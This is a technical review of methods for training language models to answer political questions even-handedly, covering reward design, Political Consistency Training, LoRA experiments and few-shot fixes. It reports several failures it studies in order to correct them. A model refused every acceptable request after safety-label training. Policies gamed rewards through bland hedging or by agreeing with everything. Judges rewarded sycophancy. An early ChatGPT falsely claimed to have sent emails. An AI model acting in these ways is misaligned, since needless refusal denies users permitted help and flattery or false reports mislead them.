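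The first model trained on the human safety labels refused every acceptable request in the test set, even though those labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The labels were fine, but only a third of the acceptable prompts came with a refusal that raters had marked as bad. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. A political dataset can easily have the same flaw. If every two-sided answer in it concerns a contested question and gets a high rating, nothing in the data teaches the reward model that a two-sided answer about whether vaccines work is bad. The developer has to include some answers of that kind and rate them low.

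A model judge is also harder to calibrate on politics than on apologies. OpenAI's largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, and a much smaller one 75%. *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to identify faults in answers to sensitive Korean questions, such as a failure to respect differing opinions. The researchers checked 53 samples of this feedback and found about 80% acceptable, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 90%. They used the feedback to rewrite answers and did not train a model on it.

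Random mistakes at that rate would slow training but largely cancel out. A judge that detects slant more readily when the slant favours conservatives is a bigger problem, because its mistakes all push the policy in the same direction.

### Rewarding character traits

Anthropic's character training rewards Claude for answers that fit written traits, which is a broader target than a list of rules. A grader can check for an apology by reading one sentence, but to check that nobody could tell whether the speaker is conservative or liberal, it has to judge how a stranger would read the whole answer, including its word choice, emphasis and omissions.

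A trait can cover failures that nobody thought to list. Sparrow used specific rules, and its raters found at least 19 conversations with harms those rules didn't cover. But a principle as broad as a trait leaves the judge a lot of discretion. Mu and colleagues make this objection to earlier methods that told a model to choose the less harmful answer. On political questions, the judge's own political lean may influence its judgments.

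Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, show how far a reward can depart from the principles behind it. They used their own method to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave, into 329 separately scored items. They then asked three open models to rank answers in line with the constitution, and worked out from the rankings how much weight each model gave to the 89 items that mattered most in their experiments. The constitution discourages sycophancy (flattering users or bending to their opinions), but the rankings by Google's Gemma 3 12B gave sycophancy a positive weight. If a developer had trained an ordinary reward model on Gemma's rankings, they would have had no easy way to notice this.

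### Political Consistency Training

The most complete public recipe for a political reward is Political Consistency Training (PCT), which Phan and colleagues published in May 2026. It uses reinforcement learning, but model judges supply all the scores, so it is not strictly RLHF. Its two goals are sentiment consistency, which means using similar tone and framing for both political sides, and helpfulness consistency, which means giving both sides real help.

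The training questions came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which has roughly a thousand entries. A language model selected about 500 that divide left from right in American or Western politics. For the sentiment goal, each topic became a plain request such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For the helpfulness goal, a model wrote requests to explain how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. The final training set had 500 prompts for each goal.

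Scoring tone requires some idea of what slanted answers look like, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two deliberately biased sample answers, called anchors, for each of the 500 topics in the sentiment set. They told it to write one as a secret left-wing activist and the other as a secret right-wing activist. In both roles it had to appear neutral and avoid false claims, so the anchors differ mainly in emphasis, sourcing and word choice.

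A sentiment judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, then places each new answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. As a guide it has a list of 38 techniques of subtle bias, such as scare quotes, or "claimed" for one side's statements and "noted" for the other's. It also grades from 0 to 2 whether the answer has real substance. A separate helpfulness judge grades the answers to the other 500 prompts from 0 to 5. The reward is

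$$r(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h) & \text{if } x \text{ is a helpfulness prompt} \\ r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{aux}}(a) & \text{if } x \text{ is a sentiment prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness grade, $b$ is the position between the anchors and $a$ is the grade for substance. On helpfulness prompts, the reward runs from −4 for gibberish through −2 for a refusal to 2 for the best answers. On sentiment prompts, balance earns 4 points at the midpoint, 2 for a moderate slant and 1 for a strong slant in either direction. The training then multiplies those points by 0, 1 or 3 for substance:

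| | No real substance (×0) | Sits on the fence (×1) | Substantive, with a conclusion (×3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate slant (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong slant (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the balance and substance scores gives a balanced but empty answer 4 × 0 = 0 points. Adding them would give it 4 points, the same as a substantive answer with a strong slant (1 + 3). Since bland answers are easy to write, the policy could then collect those 4 points on every topic.

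The table also shows that the reward can favor substance over balance. A substantive answer with a moderate slant earns 6 points, while a perfectly balanced answer that avoids taking a position earns 4. The top grade for substance requires "a genuine evaluative conclusion", and an answer that only describes what each side believes, without weighing the arguments, can score 0.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained PaLM 2 towards nearly the opposite target. The helpfulness judge in PCT would count their model's two-sided answer on factory farming as a failure. Its instructions assign a grade of 1 or 2, which earns a negative reward, to most answers that give pros and cons in response to a one-sided request. A developer who borrows PCT's reward should therefore rewrite the judges' instructions first, unless the aim is a model that argues either side on request and draws its own conclusions when asked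 a neutral question.

### Two shortcuts the reward has to block

A policy can look consistent without treating the two sides fairly if it hedges everything. If the model answers every political request with caveats and a reminder that the issue is complex, its responses about Obama and Reagan will match in tone, but neither will be useful. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, came close to this on the researchers' test. It scored 48.6% on sentiment consistency, higher than any of the newer commercial models they tested, but only 24.4% on helpfulness.

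A system prompt can shift a model in the same direction. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed.

The other shortcut is to agree with everything, writing a glowing tribute to whatever the user praises and a furious attack on whatever the user dislikes. These answers score well on helpfulness but may still use fairer language for one side than for the other. Phan and colleagues say that training on either goal alone pushes the model into one of these shortcuts, so they mix both kinds of prompt in one run. The helpfulness judge also gives its top grade only to answers that keep a measured tone and show awareness of strong opposing arguments.

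The reward never compares two answers. Each judge scores a single answer during training, and paired answers are compared only in the evaluation. Symmetry therefore depends on the judges holding both sides to the same standard. If the helpfulness judge scored praise of gun control slightly higher than praise of gun rights, the policy could learn that difference without losing any reward.

### What the training changed

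Phan and colleagues applied PCT to Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained only LoRA weights. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of requests, built from 50 pairs of topics such as Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz. GPT-5.5 judged the responses. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6% on the same measures.

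The sentiment judge grades each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. If those grades count as 100%, 50% and 0%, an average of 61.5% means that training made a big difference but between 39% and 77% of the pairs still showed some bias.

Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that was perfectly helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right would score 75%. At 95.1%, any such gap must be small, because even if one side got perfect help, the other would average about 90%.

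The trained model also improved under judges other than Gemini, which suggests that it didn't just learn to write answers that Gemini scores highly. That was a risk because Gemini supplied both the anchors and the training scores. On sentiment, the trained model scored 56.6% with Gemini as the judge, 59.8% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the original model scored between 17% and 23% with all four judges. The lower score from DeepSeek suggests that some of the improvement depends on the judge, but most of it remains even with that judge.

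The researchers' own test resembles the training data quite closely, and one of its five request formats, "Tell me how good X is", is also a training format. Anthropic's public set of paired prompts is a fairer test because it is worded quite differently. On that set, the model's even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%. Refusals fell from 4% to zero, so the model did not improve by refusing both sides.

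Phan and colleagues also tried two measures that have little to do with writing style. In one, the model repeatedly chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers calculated how many members of one group it treated as equal to a fixed number from another. Before training, Qwen3-14B's choices gave every non-white racial group much less weight than white people, typically by a factor of about 38. After PCT, the factor was about 3. For political orientations, measured against moderates, the typical factor fell from about 28 to about 5. For public figures it fell less, from about 35 to 15.

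The other measure placed the model on a scale with politicians, based on its choices between American policy proposals. Kamala Harris is at −9.6 on this scale and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still clearly on the left. The distances are rough because the politicians' positions come from another language model's simulation of their preferences. Even so, the model's choices changed although its training never involved choosing a policy.

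### Who decides where the middle is

No person labelled any of the training answers as left-wing or right-wing, which saves a lot of money. The method still needs a standard for what counts as balanced, and in PCT this depends mostly on Gemini's anchors. If the left anchors were subtle and the right anchors extreme, the midpoint between them would lie to the right of a fair account, and the reward would train the policy to aim for that midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such asymmetry.

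Phan and colleagues checked the left and right anchors from four models before choosing Gemini. A judge counted how often a model refused to play its role or slanted the answer the wrong way, and graded how easily it could tell the two anchors apart. Gemini produced usable pairs for 97.6% of topics. GPT-5.5 produced them for only 44.6%, mostly because its left and right versions were too similar. This check catches weak anchors, but it doesn't measure whether the two are equally far from the centre. A next step would be to show people on both sides a sample of the midpoint answers and ask whether each one treats them fairly, as Stray proposes. Phan and colleagues suggest testing anchors that people have written and labelled.

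The topic filter also dropped regional conflicts with no clear American left and right, which probably excludes many questions on which a model might repeat a government's line. A country with many parties would need something other than two anchors. All the training and testing used single requests. A user who mentions voting for Trump while asking for help with a cover letter might get worse help because of it, and neither judge would detect this.

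### Reward models that already lean

OpenAI's formula would add a political reward to an ordinary reward model, which may itself lean left or right. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) generated 13,855 pairs of short statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and scored them with three open reward models trained on general human preferences. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

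The researchers then removed subjective preferences from the training data as far as they could. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered scientific facts, encyclopedia facts, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. These datasets contained very little political material, and the researchers removed what they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

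Nobody knows what causes the lean. One possibility was that false statements and conservative statements happen to share some wording, such as more uses of "not". To check, the researchers trained a very simple model whose only input was short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets, a set of everyday facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

The lean also varies widely by topic. In the reward models trained on general preferences, the estimates imply that a left-leaning statement about climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than its right-leaning counterpart. On taxation, the right-leaning statement scored slightly higher. A single correction for "left-wing bias" would therefore help on some topics and make others worse.

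A reward for truth can be right to score a left-leaning statement higher, since some right-leaning claims about climate change are false. This explanation is weaker for labour unions, where the truth-trained models also preferred the left-leaning side but many of the disputes are about values. A developer who adds a reward for accuracy to prevent false balance should first test it for political lean. The test takes little compute, because it involves scoring a few thousand paired statements and requires no training.

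It also helps to check what else raises the reward model's score. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had a language model tag conversations for 19 features, such as helpfulness and eloquence, and then estimated how many points each one adds to the score. The rankings from the reward model they studied contradicted the human labels on 26% of the pairs, even though those labels were part of its training data. A developer could add political features to the tags and see whether they raise the score.

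### From biased labels to a biased model

Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether a lean in the reward reaches the policy. Gaebler and colleagues tested this step directly in 2026, with gender bias. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers switched some of the labels in a preference dataset to favour the stereotypical job and trained reward models on the altered labels. They then used each reward model to pick the best answer to every prompt, and trained a policy on those answers with SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

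With ordinary reward models, the final model recommended jobs by gender more often as the researchers corrupted more labels. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. With rewards built from the rubric of separately scored items, the recommendations hardly changed.

The rubric worked here because one of its items records whether a model treats men and women differently, but no item records which of them benefits. The reward could therefore penalise unequal treatment but could not directly favour the stereotype.

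This protection doesn't extend to political lean. The same rubric scores liberal and conservative arguments as separate items, so labels that favour liberal answers can raise the weight on liberal arguments, and the policy will then make more of them. But the developer can see and change that weight. Gaebler and colleagues did this on questions about 25 American political topics, raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three of their models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. Two could reach or pass both ends of the range of political lean among existing commercial and open models.

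Increasing the weight on helpfulness also made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma, so a developer who changes one weight should measure the political lean again afterwards. These experiments tested the reward less severely than reinforcement learning would, because the policy learned from a fixed collection of answers and could not generate new ones that exploit mistakes in the scoring.

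## Training on 300 rated answers without overfitting

The closest direct test of whether a few hundred human ratings can correct political answers is the PaLM 2 experiment in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025). It used every stage of RLHF, from human ratings to reinforcement learning. With so little data, a model can overfit, learning its training examples so closely that the improvement doesn't carry over to anything else. To check for this, the researchers trained the same model in several ways on the same answers, then tested every version on the training topics and on 30 topics left out of training.

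### Writing and rating the answers

The 300 answers cover 89 topics that the researchers picked from two American lists of controversial issues. The topics include abortion, gun regulation and the Electoral College, as well as school uniforms and bottled water. Each topic has between three and four answers on average.

Four people between 20 and 40 wrote the answers: an atheist, a Catholic, a Jew and a Muslim, living in Brazil, France and the United States. Each writer researched a topic, drafted an answer with its sources attached, and passed it to colleagues (usually two), who either approved it or sent it back with comments. The writers dropped any answer their colleagues still hadn't approved after two rounds of revision. This review catches slanted wording that the writer misses. It also removes questions where even people trying hard to be neutral couldn't agree on what was neutral,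 and a model may need the most help with those questions.

The writers also produced deliberately biased answers, alternating between opinions they shared and opinions they opposed. These took far less time to write, and the writers enjoyed them, although all four reported distress at some point during the project.

Fourteen annotators then scored the answers from 0 to 5. Four were in-house experts, and ten were paid crowd workers in the United States, recruited for a background in linguistics or a related field. Three to five people scored each answer, so the 300 labels represent 900 to 1,500 separate human judgements. Answers that averaged 3 or more counted as neutral, and 172 of the 300 did. About three quarters of the ratings fell within half a point of the answer's average. That is high agreement for political topics, though dropping the most disputed answers must have raised it.

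Four answers about the American drinking age show what the scores mean. An indignant complaint that people can die for their country but can't buy a drink scored 0. A second answer, which was polite, reported a strong movement for change and noted that most countries set the limit at 18. It scored only 2, presumably because it gave no argument for keeping the limit at 21. The third answered a leading question ("We should never lower the drinking age, don't you think?") with each side's reasoning in a sentence or two, and scored 4. The fourth made both cases with more substance, citing brain development on one side and the legal age of adulthood on the other, and scored 4.33.

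SFT learns only from the last two answers and treats them as equally good. The reward model learns from all four, and the polite one-sided answer is probably the most useful because it shows that a calm tone isn't enough. The dataset has few answers like it, with only 40 of the 300 scoring above 1 and below 3, compared with 88 at 1 or lower. The reward model therefore mostly learned to tell balanced answers from openly one-sided ones. It also had little evidence for ranking the best answers, since one rater out of three giving one extra point would account for the whole difference between 4 and 4.33.

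### Three stages on the same data

The researchers first trained the reward model by adding a rank-4 LoRA adapter (small trainable correction matrices) to the base model, which has about 20 billion parameters, and running 8,000 steps on all 300 answers. Given one neutral and one non-neutral answer, the reward model had a 99.3% chance of scoring the neutral one higher. This may overstate its accuracy on new answers, because it was trained on all the rated answers.

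SFT then trained a second adapter on the 132 answers that averaged 4 or more. It ran for 800 steps with 64 answers per step, so each answer was used about 390 times. Reinforcement learning started from that adapter and ran for 2,000 steps. The whole pipeline used the same 300 rated answers.

For comparison, the researchers also ran full SFT and full RLHF, which update all the model's weights. Another alternative, best-of-10, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The original model writes ten answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

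The test had 1,190 questions, made by putting 119 topics into ten templates such as "Tell me more about [topic]". Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 1.5, another Google model, judge whether each answer was neutral. Two other model judges checked whether the answer contained supporting detail, such as facts, examples or historical context, and whether it oversimplified. Each cell in the table gives the percentage on training topics first, then the percentage on held-out topics. All the versions received a short instruction to answer neutrally.

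| Method | Neutral | Supporting detail | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA RLHF after LoRA SFT | 99.0 / 99.3 | 84.9 / 86.0 | 8.3 / 9.3 |
| LoRA SFT | 96.9 / 97.7 | 58.3 / 66.0 | 31.2 / 31.3 |
| Full RLHF after full SFT | 96.8 / 95.0 | 84.1 / 62.9 | 37.8 / 38.2 |
| Full SFT | 94.9 / 92.3 | 80.0 / 53.7 | 42.3 / 53.3 |
| Best-of-10 | 87.1 / 86.3 | 69.8 / 69.3 | 15.8 / 15.3 |
| LoRA RLHF without SFT | 83.6 / 84.3 | 44.4 / 49.3 | 27.3 / 19.0 |
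| Original model | 80.6 / 79.7 | 36.9 / 30.7 | 58.2 / 57.0 |

### The overfitting shows up in the detail

After full RLHF, supporting detail dropped much more than neutrality when the model moved from old topics to new ones. Neutrality fell from 96.8% to 95.0%, and with 300 held-out questions a difference that small could easily be chance. Supporting detail fell from 84.1% to 62.9%, which a developer who looked only at neutrality would have missed. The 95% interval for that drop runs from about 15 to 27 points, and it would still exclude zero if the ten questions on each topic counted as a single test.

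The original model also gave less detail on the held-out topics, by about 6 points, probably because they are a bit harder. That leaves roughly 15 points of the drop to attribute to overfitting. The trained model probably loses detail on new topics because it can apply the format of a balanced answer ("supporters argue this, opponents argue that") to any dispute, but facts it has memorised about the drinking age don't help it answer questions about trade tariffs.

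Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have caused the loss of detail, since full SFT had already produced a bigger drop, from 80.0% to 53.7%. Adding reinforcement learning partly reversed that drop, raising the held-out figure to 62.9%, and cut oversimplification on held-out topics from 53.3% to 38.2%.

The LoRA version of RLHF scored 84.9% on training topics and 86.0% on held-out ones, so there was no measured drop. The uncertainty is about 5 points either way, or more if answers on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. That is enough to allow for a small drop but not a 21-point one.

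In the LoRA versions, SFT produced most of the improvement in neutrality, and reinforcement learning mainly improved the quality of the answers. Over all 1,190 questions, the judge considered about 35 answers non-neutral after SFT alone and about 11 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also raised supporting detail from 60% to 85% and cut oversimplification from 31% to 9%. A developer who only wants the model to stop taking sides might reasonably skip reinforcement learning.

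Skipping SFT was a mistake, though. Reinforcement learning from the original model reached only about 84% neutrality, less than best-of-10 achieved with the same reward model. The reward model could pick out good answers from ten written by the original model, so the problem must have been the policy update. Perhaps 2,000 steps, half of them a warm-up at reduced strength, were too few to change the model's behavior without SFT first.

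The instruction to answer neutrally also raised the original model's neutrality score on the training topics from 40% to 81%. The fair baseline for judging the training is therefore about 80%, since anyone can add the instruction without training the model. But the instruction reduced supporting detail from 56% to 37% and increased oversimplification from 37% to 58%. The model trained with SFT and then LoRA RLHF depended much less on the instruction, scoring 94% on neutrality without it on both sets of topics.

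### Whether LoRA deserves the credit

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that methods which train few parameters generalise better when data are scarce. Their results fit that conclusion, but the LoRA and full versions also differed in other ways. Full RLHF ran for 8,000 reinforcement learning steps, four times as many as the LoRA version. Full SFT might also have done better with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The best rate the researchers found for it was 0.0001, the lowest they tried.

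Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was consistently about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. Hoffmann's team used a rate of 0.0001 for both LoRA and full SFT. If that rate suited LoRA, it was probably too high for full SFT, which may explain some of the full models' overfitting.

The LoRA adapter trained on the political dataset's 132 best answers was large enough to memorise them all. The answers contain perhaps 20,000 tokens, and the adapter had about 6 million weights, or 300 per token. Adapters also had spare capacity in a larger maths experiment by Thinking Machines, who estimate that reinforcement learning gives a model roughly one bit of information per answer it tries. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, the experiment provided about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has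 about 3 million weights. If LoRA does protect against overfitting, it must do so by some means other than the adapter's small size, such as by limiting the kinds of change that training can make.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that the effect of training settings can easily be mistaken for a difference between methods. They trained small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, repeating most runs 15 times. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed on the one architecture where they chose both rates by the same search. LoRA also did not guarantee good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The trained models flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, depending on the version, while a larger model with no such training flagged 2% to 3%.

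Some evidence from reinforcement learning does favour LoRA. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on a hard competition test, where it reasons at length before answering. Full fine-tuning cut its score from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA version scored 0.467. Verma attributes the drop to changes in the model's input and output layers, which LoRA left untouched. But Verma also warns that the comparison did not isolate one factor, and the full version had trained for twice as many steps as the LoRA one. In both experiments where full fine-tuning did badly, the full version had also trained for longer.

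Outside the low-data setting, LoRA and full fine-tuning usually perform about equally well. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that RLHF with LoRA can match or slightly beat full fine-tuning. The rank seems to matter little for the reward model. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models at rank 1 were about as accurate as those at rank 16.

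A developer with 300 ratings should probably still start with LoRA, which needs less compute and did better in the only direct comparison on political answers. But LoRA may not prevent overfitting. With either method, the developer can guard against it more reliably by measuring how much supporting detail the model gives on held-out topics during training, and stopping when that amount starts to fall.

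### How demanding the test was

The researchers took the held-out topics from different websites than the training topics, but many of the subjects are closely related. Training covered fracking, alternative energy, felon voting and voting machines, while the held-out set included offshore drilling, nuclear energy and voter ID laws. Other held-out topics, such as cryptocurrency and concussions in football, are less similar to anything in training. Nearly all the topics are American controversies or familiar to Americans, and all the questions are in English, so a good score isn't evidence of how well the model handles other countries' politics or other languages.

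The wording varied even less than the topics, because both sets used the same ten templates. This therefore tests new topics but hardly tests new phrasing. Six of the templates lean towards a side, and three of those explicitly ask for one side's arguments, such as "Can you give me some argument against [topic]?" These three account for 357 of the 1,190 questions. A one-sided reply to them counts as a failure here, so the original model's 40% score without the neutrality instruction makes it look more biased than OpenAI or Anthropic would consider it.

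The model judge matched the human verdict on 95% of the 300 rated answers, but 220 of those were easy to judge because their average ratings were 1 or below or 4 or above. After this training, a model rarely writes a rant. Its remaining failures are more likely to be a missing argument or a loaded word, and the judge was tested on only a few dozen borderline answers. The rise in neutrality from 97% to 99%, or 24 answers, is therefore uncertain. The gains in detail and simplification are much larger, but the researchers give no accuracy figures for the judges that measured them.

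More detail isn't always an improvement, because some of it may be wrong. When asked about gerrymandering, the model trained with LoRA RLHF added that the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that partisan gerrymandering is "not unconstitutional". The Court actually held that federal courts cannot decide such claims. The judge for supporting detail looks for specific information but isn't instructed to check it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their trained models make things up, as language models generally do, and that 300 well-sourced examples are unlikely to fix this. Rewarding detail could make the problem worse, so a developer who copies the method should add a factual check.

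The test questions were also all single messages, so no user pushed back on an answer. The experiment used only one family of models, PaLM 2, which is now old. Phan and colleagues provide some evidence that the approach isn't specific to PaLM 2. They made a newer model more even-handed by training only LoRA weights, though with rewards from model judges.

### Telling the model who judged its answers

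The annotators in Google's experiment were trained and mostly agreed with each other. Other developers may have to use feedback that leans toward one political side. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make such feedback less harmful by labeling each training prompt with the evaluator's point of view. Ideally, the model then learns what a progressive editor wants, for example, without learning to answer everyone that way. After training, the developer can ask for what an unbiased evaluator would want.

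To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write training data with a known bias. The final set contained 3,150 pairs of requests, each with one progressive and one conservative request. The answers to each pair suited one of four editorial profiles, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive profile, progressive requests got strong answers and conservative requests got weak ones, and under a conservative profile the reverse was true.

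They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on these answers, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and no reinforcement learning. They trained one version without labels, one with the correct labels, and one with shuffled labels that no longer matched the answers. They tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 published paired prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. In the test, they gave the labelled versions an "unbiased" label, which had never appeared in training.

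On average over five runs, the version without labels treated 49.8% of the pairs evenly, the one with shuffled labels 49.4%, and the one with correct labels 64.8%. The shuffled labels gave no benefit, so the improvement can't have come merely from putting the word "unbiased" in the prompt. Refusals fell from about 4% to 0.5%.

But the model had scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction before this training. Training on the biased answers lowered its score by 32 points, and the correct labels reduced that drop by 15 points. Leaving out the biased feedback is clearly better if the developer can do it. Labels might be worthwhile when the biased feedback can't be separated from useful feedback, provided the developer knows which way each evaluator leans.

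The result also affects how to interpret the Google findings. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on prompts they had screened for overlap with the test, and the slant still spread to prompts outside the training set. Good generalisation is therefore useful only if the labels are sound, because an adapter that carries neutrality from the drinking age to trade tariffs could carry a rater's bias just as far.

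Harris and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in a second experiment, on arithmetic. Another open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as right or wrong. A program supplied the rewards, which the researchers set to encourage flattery. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. The label gave this suggestibility as a percentage, which never went below 33% during training.

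When the researchers set the label to 0%, the model trained with correct labels had a false-agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with about 48% for the versions trained with shuffled labels or none. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. The model learned to follow the label in six of them and kept agreeing with users who were wrong in the other three.

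## How many labelled examples a fix needs

In the PaLM 2 experiment, 300 rated answers were enough, but Hoffmann and colleagues published no run with fewer, so 150 might have worked as well. They kept the dataset small because earlier researchers had trained good text classifiers on about 80 examples, and a reward model does a similar job. Four years before the PaLM 2 experiment, OpenAI researchers had also used 80 examples to change how GPT-3 answered sensitive questions, including political ones.

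### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, first chose eight categories of sensitive topic, such as health, terrorism and political opinion, then wrote down how the model should treat each one. They wanted the model to be nonpartisan on politics, except where human rights or the law were at stake, and to oppose interference with democratic processes.

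Next the researchers wrote 70 questions on broad subjects, including history, science and government policy. One was about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. After testing the model, they added ten questions on the categories where it was still weak. A professional writer wrote the answers, because the model's output had been worse in an earlier attempt that used answers by one of the researchers.

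The researchers used only SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, to train eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They went through the examples only twice. They also trained control versions on 100 passages from sources such as books and Wikipedia. The passages matched the answers in length but promoted no particular values.

The test had 40 new questions, five per category, including "Are Democrats or Republicans better?" Each model answered every question three times. Three people, who didn't know which model had written each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the stated position. For the largest model, the average political rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58. Its ratings in the other seven categories also rose, by between 0.21 points (terrorism) and 1.80 points (questions about beauty and likeability). Larger models gained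 more than smaller ones. The largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on 12 of 18 tests of general ability.

One published answer shows what a rating of about 3.58 means. A user asked how to correct electoral votes "so the right person wins". The original GPT-3 advised acting before the result was certified to Congress. The corrected model gave a much better answer, that no such procedure exists, but it didn't object to interfering with an election.

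The political result comes from five questions, or 15 answers per model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The control is also imperfect, because encyclopaedia passages don't teach a model to answer questions. The original GPT-3 sometimes responded to a question with a sermon or an anecdote, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to give an answer at all. A current chatbot can already do that, so it would have less to gain.

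Solaiman and Dennison found nothing similar in the training set for 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model did not simply memorise its 80 answers. They published five of the ten targeted examples. These deal with a cheating spouse, a violent spouse, likeability, beauty and a boss who yells, and none is about politics.

### Why a few examples can be enough

The usual explanation is that the model can already do what the developer wants. Its pretraining data included both neutral encyclopaedia articles and partisan rants, and it can write either. RLHF only has to make neutral answers more likely, which takes far less information than teaching the model to write them from scratch.

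The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named in *LIMA*, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test it, they trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, using only SFT. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

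A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a targeted fix. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and the model often lost track over several turns. The researchers added 30 conversations and trained it again. In ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so it must have learned most of that ability earlier.

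OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman, who led ChatGPT's creation, recalled that early versions would claim to have sent an email when they couldn't. "Something like 30 examples" of the model explaining that it lacked an ability fixed the problem, even mixed in with all the other training data. The fix also carried over to abilities that the examples didn't mention. Schulman was speaking from memory and gave no measurements. The problem was also easier than a political one, since everyone agrees on whether a chatbot can send email.

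The hypothesis leaves words like "knowledge" and "format" undefined, which makes it hard to test. Critics took it to mean that performance should level off after very little further training, and showed that on many tasks it doesn't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore restated the hypothesis in terms of program length:

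$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target performance and $\theta$ are the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can use the model and must contain whatever the adaptation needs, such as compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. If the shortest program that reaches $\delta$ is very short, the model already contained nearly everything the task requires.

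Nobody can compute that minimum exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. The researchers tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that as little as 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. The 132 best answers in the PaLM 2 experiment come to very roughly 100 kilobytes of plain text. Models that had only been pretrained needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had been through post-training (later training such as SFT and RLHF) needed far less. This is encouraging for targeted fixes, which usually start from a finished chatbot, although neutrality wasn't one of the tasks.

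*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports less encouraging results. It compared models trained on 1,000 general examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The specialised models did much better at their tasks. Yet when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using a general prompt about quality, it preferred those from the generally trained model, even though many were wrong.

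The same could happen with a political fix. A few examples may be enough to teach a model to write "supporters argue" and "opponents argue", and a judge looking for balance may then pass answers whose arguments are thin or false. The fully fine-tuned PaLM 2 models had roughly this problem on new topics, where they stayed neutral but lost much of their supporting detail.

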